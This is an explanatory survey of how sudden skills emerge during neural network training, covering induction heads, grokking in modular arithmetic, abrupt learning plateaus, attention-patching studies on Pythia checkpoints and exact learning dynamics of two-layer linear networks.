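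Other experiments support the causal link in controlled settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer's behaviour on a minimal task to 19 quantities. Three of these make up an induction head, and the loss dropped when those three grew. Training only those three gave nearly the same result. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests head removal in fully trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are larger than the models in which Olsson and colleagues removed heads. On artificial sequences, removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest much worse, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

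Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of eight small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head affected in-context copying at least as much as removing the head. A model that can copy by other means also forms fewer induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. They had 4 induction heads on a test with 128-token sequences, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet copied better. The component is a modern counterpart to smeared keys, but it does the copying itself instead of helping ordinary heads do it.

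The evidence is weaker for the broad hypothesis about in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the usual text but excluded from the loss every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the previous token. This removed the training signal from 31.7% of tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not by itself explain the poor copying.

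Şahin and colleagues then tested tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should answer "Cairo". Across 34 such tasks, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct answer often appears among the examples by chance. With those cases excluded, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the altered one 22.1%, and both began to improve at similar points in training.

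The altered model's in-context learning score never rose suddenly; it got worse. In the ordinary model, the rise disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict. The 2022 score therefore seems to have mostly measured the model learning to copy. The experiment shows that other in-context skills can develop without the phase change, but it doesn't prove that they can develop without induction heads, because the altered model still had some weak ones.

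Different heads may be responsible for those skills. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified heads that copy whole words or concepts. They found that these heads matter for tasks such as word-by-word translation, while the token-copying heads matter for repeating nonsense. Barez and colleagues report evidence that, later in training, some induction heads turn into heads that carry information about the task, and that these come to matter most for learning from examples.

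Language models learn some uses of context far later than copying. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, wrote prompts that define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big and "-nak" for many. Each prompt shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the missing one. The model must combine the definitions to answer correctly, because copying the closest example gives a wrong answer. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the closest example influenced the answer more than the requested property did until somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. The model beat chance on a four-option version only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and began to produce the missing form without options at about 3.6 trillion. Only four of the 16 public checkpoint series examined finished above the study's accuracy threshold.

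## What does grokking show, and how does it differ from a sudden drop in training loss?

The language models above gained skills while they were still getting better at predicting their training text. In grokking, a network first learns to answer its training examples almost perfectly, and only much later starts to answer examples it has never seen. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in transformers with about 400,000 parameters.

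### Filling in a table

The task is like completing a multiplication table in which half the entries are missing. The best-known run used division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around to 0 after 96, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The full table has 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half and held back the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from how they combine.

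Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Meanwhile, the held-out loss rose, presumably because the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, cutting the training data by 1% increased the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. The networks still fit the training examples in 1,000 to 10,000 steps and eventually reached 100% accuracy on held-out entries. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

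The million-step delay is an extreme case. Power and colleagues trained that run for ten times their usual number of steps and without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most alternatives.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside the network during the wait, for the task of addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch, or pass through the data. Held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

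The network turned out to add by rotation. Picture the 113 numbers spaced evenly around a circle: adding b to a means turning from a's position through b's angle, and the wrap-around takes care of itself. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way.
2. It combines them using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the corresponding identity for the sine.
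3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two cosines separates it from the correct answer. This network used five values of k, called its key frequencies.

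Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by editing the network. When they removed the directions in the MLP's output that carry the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) expected from random guessing. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Networks trained from other random seeds used other frequencies but the same algorithm.

### Three stages of training

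Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints using two progress measures. For the restricted loss, they removed everything from the network's output scores except a constant and the key frequencies, which shows how well the checkpoint would do with the rotation circuit alone. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and tested on the training examples, which shows how well the checkpoint could do by memorization.

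| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat, low | Flat, high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rotation circuit was in place well before held-out accuracy jumped. Accuracy lagged because the network's output scores add together contributions from the circuit and the memorizing weights. On a training pair, both favour the right answer, so the circuit can gradually replace the memorizing weights without changing the training loss. On a held-out pair, the memorizing weights contribute only noise. Suppose the circuit adds 3 points to the right answer and the noise adds 5 to a wrong one, so the network gets it wrong. If the circuit's contribution rises to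 4.5 while the noise shrinks to 4, the network gets it right. When this happens for many pairs at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the internal change is slow. Consistent with this, keeping only the key frequencies made earlier checkpoints more accurate, before the full network had improved.

Some of the internal change was fast. The weights shrank smoothly during circuit formation but sharply during cleanup. Held-out loss also fell suddenly, even though it can change smoothly, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues speculate that cleanup speeds up as the circuit improves.

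They attribute the switch to weight decay, because the rotation circuit can fit the data with smaller weights than memorization can. The weights needed for memorization also grow with each additional example, while those needed for the general rule stay the same size, which would explain the effect of dataset size. Their networks generalized immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs, but had not generalized after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%.

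The progress measures are much better for explaining grokking than for predicting it. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. In Nanda and colleagues' study, all five seeds finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times, and the study gives no way to calculate those times in advance.

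### Does the size of the weights cause the delay?

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed a more general explanation in *Omnigrok*, based on the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They held the norm at various values and minimized the training loss at each. Training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped, high when the norm is very small and close to zero beyond a certain point. Held-out loss is U-shaped and is lowest in a narrow range of norms.

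A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a solution that fits the training examples but generalizes badly. The training loss is then almost flat, so the gradient provides little push in any direction, and weight decay slowly shrinks the norm until it reaches the range where networks generalize. If γ is the strength of the decay, the norm falls roughly as e^(−γt), so the wait is

t ≈ ln(starting norm / critical norm) / γ

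Halving the weight decay should therefore double the time the network takes to generalize. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with modular addition, this time was inversely proportional to the weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

The researchers also used the theory to produce grokking where it does not normally occur. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. The network fitted the training images quickly but improved on test images much later. On film reviews, with 1,000 examples and initial weights six times the usual size, the network overfitted within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, though the improvement was less sharp. Tripling the initial weights delayed generalization on a task about the properties of molecules. They nearly eliminated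 grokking on modular addition by starting with smaller weights and rescaling them after every step to keep their norm constant.

These interventions show that weight size can control the delay, but later work found that networks can grok without their weight norm falling. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its norm was rising. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction. However, *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) reports that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and less sharply.

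Kumar and colleagues argue that the delay comes from a change in how the network learns. During an early "lazy" stage, the network fits the training examples using its initial features, which hardly change. It later enters a "rich" stage, in which it learns features suited to the task. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier and lengthens the delay, while a small constant can remove the delay, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Large initial weights also make training lazier, so this account can explain the *Omnigrok* experiments without giving the weight norm a special role.

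A more recent experiment found that the weight norm affected how long networks took to grok, but that they did not need to reach one particular norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first let small networks train freely on modular addition. For a given table size and weight decay, the norm at grokking varied by only 1–2% across different amounts of training data, which suggested a threshold. They then held the norm at 0.85 to 1.15 times that value throughout training. The networks grokked at every setting, but the wait grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. Layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, changed the effect because the size of the weights no longer set the size of the outputs.

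Grokking does not require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. The linear case was highly contrived, with two training points and specially chosen starting weights, but it still shows that a network-specific mechanism such as the rotation circuit can explain some cases of grokking but not all.

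### How abrupt learning differs

Abrupt learning also combines a long wait with a rapid improvement, but during the wait the network has not yet fitted its training examples.

| During the wait | Grokking | Abrupt learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Already low | Stuck at a higher value |
| Held-out loss | Much higher than training loss | About the same as training loss, if the data are always new |
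| What later improves | Held-out performance | Training and held-out performance together |

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. Each training step used 256 newly generated sequences, so the network had no fixed set of examples to memorize. The loss levelled off and then dropped. During the plateau, the network could produce the first output, which is a copy of the first input, but little else. Meanwhile, the share of its attention on the relevant inputs gradually rose. Grokking and sudden drops in training loss both involve hidden progress like this, but here the network had no memorized solution to remove.

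Limiting the data can turn abrupt learning into grokking. In an appendix to their study, Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers. When it saw new random sums at every step, the training and test losses coincided, falling in several sharp drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. When they restricted it to 700 sums, it grokked. They found the same contrast when they trained a network to predict repeated sequences. With unlimited data, the loss dropped sharply when induction heads formed, much as it did in the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, but with 512 examples the network grokked. An appendix to *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) describes a similar change in small transformers trained on linear regression, which produced grokking-like curves when the training set was limited to 8,192 tasks.

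These experiments suggest that the general solution can take a long time to develop in either case. With a small dataset, the network can memorize the examples, which lowers the training loss early, so the later improvement is visible only on held-out examples. With new data at every step, memorization doesn't help, and the improvement appears in the training loss itself. By this standard, the induction-head transition in language models resembles abrupt learning more than grokking.

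### A similar delay in pre-training

Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so classical grokking should be rare in pre-training. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets and networks with initial weights much larger than usual. They add that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

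Grokking is hard to look for in pre-training because there is no natural division between examples the model has trained on and examples it hasn't. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues created one in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (June 2026). They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested grammar with sentence pairs from BLiMP, the benchmark used in the BERT study. From each pair they extracted the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

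The lag is the number of steps between the exposed pairs reaching 80% accuracy and the unexposed pairs reaching it. The table shows the results for three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

| Example (ungrammatical version in brackets) | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond is selling this sketch (sketches). | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Paula references (reference) Robert. | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
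| The students (student) perform. | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, 80% not reached |
| The mushroom went (gone) bad. | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| There is soon (willing) to be a cat existing. | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

To check that the lags were not an accident of group size, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the pairs 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. For each phenomenon, in at least two runs, such large lags were rare among the random divisions. However, a phenomenon had to meet this condition to be included in the main analysis. Six phenomena had met the earlier criteria, and one of them showed no lag in any run, so the result holds for five of the six. Four more had dropped out because accuracy on their unexposed pairs never reached 80%.

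The analogy with grokking is loose. The models improve on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but they are far from having fitted their training data. Training loss was still 4.00 at step 2,000, down from 7.59 at step 100. Improvement on unfamiliar phrases lags by a few hundred steps, whereas Power and colleagues' network took about a thousand times as long to generalize as to memorize. The improvement is also not especially sudden. Accuracy on the "this sketch" pairs was 28% at step 300, 70% at step 500, 72% at step 600 and 90% at step 2,000. The difference in log-probability between the right and wrong sentences rose over the same period.

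It is also unclear whether exposure itself causes the lag. Muckatira and colleagues counted phrases from all 2,000 steps, so an "exposed" phrase may first have appeared after the model was already getting that pair right. Exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, which the model would learn sooner anyway. Random divisions cannot rule this out, because they mix common and rare words in both groups. A stricter test would count only the text seen before each checkpoint and compare phrases with equally common words. Muckatira and colleagues also stress that a model can encounter a rule without encountering every phrase that follows it. For example, a model that was never trained on "this sketch" has probably encountered "this book" many times.

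The 35- and 130-million-parameter models also generally learned the exposed pairs first. On most phenomena, the smallest model reached 80% on unexposed pairs earlier than the largest. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to learn general patterns sooner. But the largest model trained with half the learning rate, which could have slowed it regardless of its size.

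## What changes inside the network when a skill appears?

Nanda and colleagues could follow grokking inside their network because they had already worked out the algorithm it learned. Nobody has such a complete description of most language model skills, so Baherwani and colleagues looked for two neighbouring checkpoints where a model's answer changes from wrong to right, and tested how much of the difference comes from attention.

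### Four skills in fifty training runs

The study covers Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. It tests four skills, using one prompt for each:

- copying, with the prompt that counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8
- repeating a word, where the model has seen "attention" as the two tokens "atten" and "tion" and must complete a second "atten"
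- continuing a numbered list
- indirect object identification, where a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient

Examples of the same skill can appear at different times in the same run, so a single prompt gives a sharper date than many prompts tested together. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that one circuit does the copying while others control when it happens, and that these circuits develop at different rates. A model that passes one prompt may still fail others. All ten seeds at 410 million parameters completed the counting prompt, but only seven passed every copying example in a follow-up test.

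The point in training at which each skill appeared varied considerably between seeds, and was earlier on average in larger models. Even small models learned to complete "attention" early in training, while most seeds at around 124 million parameters never learned to name Mary. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds to the initial weights. However, the seeds also differ in data order, and the software that van der Wal and colleagues used shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so no two seeds trained on quite the same sequences. These runs therefore can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the training text.

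In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore did not create the jump, but the checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, so the change could have been gradual between them.

### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

If S is the table of a head's attention weights and V holds the information available at each token, the head's output is SV. Baherwani and colleagues replaced S and left V alone, a technique called patching:

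1. Run the checkpoint after emergence on the prompt and record one head's attention weights, S′.
2. Run the checkpoint before emergence on the same prompt, but make that head output S′V instead of SV.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct token changes.
4. Repeat this for every head, rank the heads by their effect, and patch the top 16 together.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that at the earlier checkpoint, a head with all its attention on the "9" in the counting prompt would add 4 points to the score of "9" as the next token. The prompt has 17 numbers, so if the head spreads its attention evenly across them, it adds only 4/17, or about 0.2 points. If the patched pattern puts 90% of the attention on "9", the head adds 3.6 points, even though the network's weights haven't changed.

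Patching the 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Patching fewer heads recovered less, so no single head was responsible. On the counting prompt, one of the top heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that needed copying, which are the two halves of an induction circuit. On the prompt about Mary and John, one head that had wrongly given much of its attention to "John" now gave most of it to "Mary".

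The recovery shows that the earlier checkpoint could already turn the right information into the right answer if attention delivered it. It doesn't show that only the attention heads had changed. A head calculates its attention weights from the output of earlier layers, so an improvement in an embedding (the list of numbers that first represents a token) or an MLP can also produce a better pattern, and the patch brings in the effects of that improvement. The recovery also doesn't explain why the pattern changed at that point in training.

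The choice of heads is another weakness. Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads with the largest effects on a prompt and then measured the recovery on that same prompt. Sixteen heads are also a third of the 48 in the 70-million-parameter model, but only 4% of the 384 in the largest one. A stricter test would choose the heads on one prompt and patch them on another. The follow-up test is a partial substitute, comparing the top 16 heads for two copying examples in each of the seven 410-million-parameter seeds that passed. On average, six heads were in both sets, compared with one or two expected by chance, but the overlap ranged from two to ten heads across seeds.

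Baherwani and colleagues also excluded heads that were becoming attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token whatever the text. Many of the heads with the largest effects were becoming sinks. Judging from the study's chance figures, this exclusion removed about 30% to 70% of the heads in the largest models, depending on the seed. It makes the remaining patterns easier to interpret but may leave out part of the cause. For example, a head that shifts its attention to the first token might help by no longer adding irrelevant information.

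A patch between neighbouring checkpoints identifies the heads that mattered when the skill appeared, but the finished model may rely on others. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads through training in three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token. About two thirds of the final induction heads were identifiable within the first 0.3–2% of training. But many other early induction heads later stopped acting as induction heads, and of all the heads in either the early or the final set, only about a third were in both. Xu took measurements at ten or fewer points in each model's training, which limits what the study can show about how quickly changes happened. In one OLMo model, the share of attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring measurements, but these were 147 billion tokens apart.

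The patch also relies on changes that affect the whole network and have no obvious link to a particular skill. Gopalani and Hu found that within the first few training steps, Pythia's hidden states for different tokens become nearly parallel, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the average cosine similarity between hidden states (1 means the same direction) was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how distinct documents are from one another inside Pythia-1.4B, and how varied the tokens are within each document. Between steps 256 and 512, most measurements from the deeper layers moved into the range typical of trained models. Patching attention into a network that had not yet gone through these changes would probably achieve much less.

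### A task with a known attention pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks in which the data determine it exactly. In the linear-map task, the model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on its own set of three input bits, which stays fixed throughout training. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise.

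Suppose the fifth output depends on inputs 2, 7 and 11. If these are 1, 0 and 1, their sum is 2, which is even, so the output is 0. If input 11 changes to 0, the output becomes 1. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs from 16, and a model that uses only two of the right ones predicts no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to make the output 0 or 1.

As a one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the task, its loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus. Each drop came from learning one output bit. The loss on that bit fell from about 0.69, the value for guessing, to almost zero, which lowered the average over all 16 outputs by only about 0.04. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from attending almost evenly across the inputs to focusing on the relevant ones. Runs with different random seeds learned the output bits in different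 orders.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether finding the relevant inputs was the bottleneck by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. An attention head turns its scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total. If all 16 inputs have equal scores, the three relevant ones together get 19% of the attention. A bonus of 3 multiplies each of their exponentiated scores by about 20, which raises their combined share to 82%. With this kind of bonus, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bonus finished learning in under 1,000.

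The attention pattern was hardest to learn when about half the inputs mattered, likely because that is when there are the most possible combinations of inputs.

| Input bits | Ways to choose half of them | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | Learned, however many inputs mattered |
| 16 | 12,870 | Harder, especially when about half mattered |
| 32 | About 601 million | Almost never learned in 10,000 steps, unless one input or all of them mattered |

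Longer contexts also made simple patterns harder to find. In a second task, the model predicts how a row of coloured cells changes over time. Each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, so the relevant cells are always next to each other. Longer rows still meant longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bias, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. (The number of tokens per step was constant, so longer rows also meant fewer separate examples per step, which may have contributed to the difficulty.)

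Gopalani and Hu had earlier found the same bottleneck in their task of adding neighbouring numbers. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. They also compared attention with other components by giving new networks parts from a trained one. Networks given the trained attention and embeddings learned the rest without a noticeable plateau, but the plateau remained in those given a trained MLP, or trained embeddings and a trained readout.

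The difficulty partly depends on how transformers learn which positions to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues also tried MLP-Mixer, a design that learns a fixed way of combining positions instead of calculating attention from the content. MLP-Mixer learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer, but did worse on the coloured cells.

### Why the right pattern takes so long to learn

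*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) derives the length of the plateau in a simplified model. The input is a sequence of T vectors, each a list of d random numbers, and the correct output depends only on the last vector. The model must learn to attend to that vector and transform it into the correct output.

At first, the model spreads its attention evenly over T vectors, so the last vector, which is the relevant one, gets a share of only 1/T. The output weights are zero, so changing the attention doesn't affect the output, and the attention gets no training signal. The output weights do get a signal, but it is weak because the relevant vector's share is so small. They grow slowly until better attention begins to reduce the loss. From then on, improvements in the attention and the output weights strengthen each other's training signal.

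The plateau's length is roughly proportional to T√d, where T is the length of the sequence and d is the size of the vectors, so doubling T or quadrupling d about doubles the plateau. If the relevant vector appears B times, the plateau is about B times shorter, because attention spread evenly over the sequence already gives that vector B times the weight. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a similar task, the plateau depended on the same quantities, but with different exponents (0.80 for sequence length and 1.29 for vector size).

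They then trained transformers on lists of paired symbols. The model receives one symbol from a pair and must give its partner, a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs raised to the power of 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made training take nearly five times as long to reach that accuracy. Repeating the relevant symbol within the list shortened this time by up to a factor of four, but too much repetition led the model to learn strategies that failed on lists without repeats.

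Zucchet and colleagues leave open how much emergence this mechanism explains. Networks without attention can also improve suddenly, and most reports of emergence at large scale involve both longer training and larger models.

### Assembling an induction head

The attention pattern is only one part of an induction head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the parts separately in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. Accuracy stalled at 50%, because the model only guessed between the two labels in the prompt, and then rose suddenly to almost 100%.

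Singh and colleagues trained a version of the network with only one active head in the second layer. They supplied some parts of the circuit from the start by fixing their internal values, a method they call clamping, and let the network learn the rest.

| Parts supplied | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
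| The whole previous-token operation | A sudden change lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token operation and copying | Almost smoothly |
| Everything except copying | Smoothly |

In one study, researchers concluded that the sudden change comes from three parts that must develop together: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current token against it, and copying the result. Supplying the previous-token attention pattern alone made little difference, so attention is not always the bottleneck. A larger variety of characters in the data slowed the matching but not the copying, and a larger variety of labels had the opposite effect.

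The full network also had many redundant heads. Removing its strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about 1%, and keeping that head while removing all the others in its layer left accuracy at 98%. Any one of the heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly. Removing heads from a trained model may therefore not show how much they sped up learning.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes an induction head using three quantities that correspond closely to these parts, and proves the order in which they grow. Its task also consists of item-label pairs. Copying to the output develops first, because even an untrained attention layer returns an average that contains a trace of the correct label. Matching develops next, because each label's position already holds a faint trace of the item before it. Attention to the previous token develops last, and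 grows quickly once the other two are in place.

With N pairs in the context, copying takes training time proportional to N to emerge, while the complete induction head takes time proportional to N². Doubling a large number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to emerge, close to the nearly fivefold increase that Zucchet and colleagues measured. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step averages over all possible data, and that the question always concerns the last pair. It also uses a modified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the previous one.

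These assumptions make the formula a poor guide to pre-training, where Aoyama and colleagues found that very short sequences prevented induction heads from forming.

### Skills that arrive in sequence

Baherwani and colleagues caution that their language models had fewer than 1 billion parameters and that their prompts test elementary skills. They leave open whether the findings hold for larger models and more complex skills. For instance, a skill that draws on several mechanisms might not appear all at once.

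*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies such a skill in a four-layer transformer. The model reads equations such as "ab = c", where the letters stand for elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, like the numbers 0 to 4 under addition modulo 5. The letters' meanings change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to work out the answers from earlier equations.

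The model acquired its abilities in the same order across seeds:

1. It learned where the equals signs and commas go.
2. It learned which letters belong to the same group, and began to favour both letters in a question as possible answers.
3. It learned to copy the answer from an earlier occurrence of the same equation, and then from the equation with its two letters swapped. This coincided with a sharp drop in loss.
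4. It gradually became better at using the identity and at ruling out answers.
5. It began to solve some questions that require chaining several equations together, though its accuracy on these was only about 60% at the end of training.

The identity is the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. If e is the identity, the answer to "ex" is x. The model raises the scores of both e and x, then lowers the score of e. It learned the first step earlier in training, so its accuracy on these questions reached about 50% well before it could reliably choose the right letter.

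Some answers can be found by ruling out the others. Suppose a group has the elements p, q and r, and the context contains "pp = q" and "pr = p". In a group, combining p with different elements always gives different results, so "pq" can't be q or p and must be r. Both this method and the use of the identity require lowering the scores of wrong answers, which Todd and colleagues suggest is why the two improved together.

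They traced the copying mostly to a single head in the last layer. They ran the model on one sequence where copying was possible and another where it wasn't, and transferred each head's output from the first to the second. Transferring this head's output raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head's output raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also lowers the score of the identity.

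On questions that copying can't answer, overall accuracy rose abruptly during training. But the network improved gradually at using the identity and at eliminating wrong answers, two methods that can solve about two thirds of these questions.

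## Why does gradual training produce sudden improvement?

The algebra network's accuracy on the hard questions jumped, although each training step changed its weights only slightly. The same mismatch appears in a network with two weights, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

### A network with two weights

The network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. The correct output is sx, where s is a fixed number. Only the product u = ab matters, and training is complete when u = s. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the average loss is

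L = ½(s − ab)²

Moving each weight against its slope gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is time in units of the learning time constant, which is 1 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit is 1,000 steps.

Suppose the weights start out small, positive and equal, which researchers call a balanced start. They then receive the same updates and stay equal, so a² = b² = u. The product rule gives

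du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

How fast u grows depends on both the remaining error, s − u, and what the network has already learned, u. Early on, the error is large but u is tiny, so u grows slowly. Growth is fastest at u = s/2, then slows as the error shrinks. Plotted against time, u follows an S-shaped curve, with a long flat stretch, a steep rise and a levelling off.

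The flat stretch comes from having two layers. With a single weight θ, the equation would be dθ/dt = s − θ, and learning would be fastest at the start. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the difference as feedback between layers. The size of each weight determines how fast the other can grow, so both grow slowly while they are small.

The time needed to get from a starting strength u₀ to a strength u is

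t = (1/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

For s = 1, this gives the following times.

| Starting strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 |
| 0.000001 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.20 |

Starting from a smaller value lengthens the plateau but leaves the rise unchanged. The rise therefore takes up a smaller share of the time needed to reach 90%, falling from 48% in the top row to 27% in the bottom row, which makes it look more abrupt on a chart of the whole run.

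During the plateau, u keeps growing. While it is small, it grows about tenfold every 1.15 units of time, but an increase from 0.001 to 0.01 only lowers the loss from 0.499 to 0.490. The next two tenfold increases produce nearly all of the drop in loss.

### Several things to learn

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived this equation for linear networks with many inputs and outputs. The paper splits the correlation between inputs and outputs into components, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The strength of each component is its value of s. The network learns each component along a separate S-curve, which rises earlier and faster for stronger components.

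If two components with strengths 1 and 0.25 both start at 0.001, the strong one is 90% learned at time 4.55 and the weak one is 10% learned at time 6.64, so there is a short pause between them. If both start at 0.000001, these times become 8.01 and 20.46. In this second case, the loss drops, stays almost flat for about 12 units of time, and drops again.

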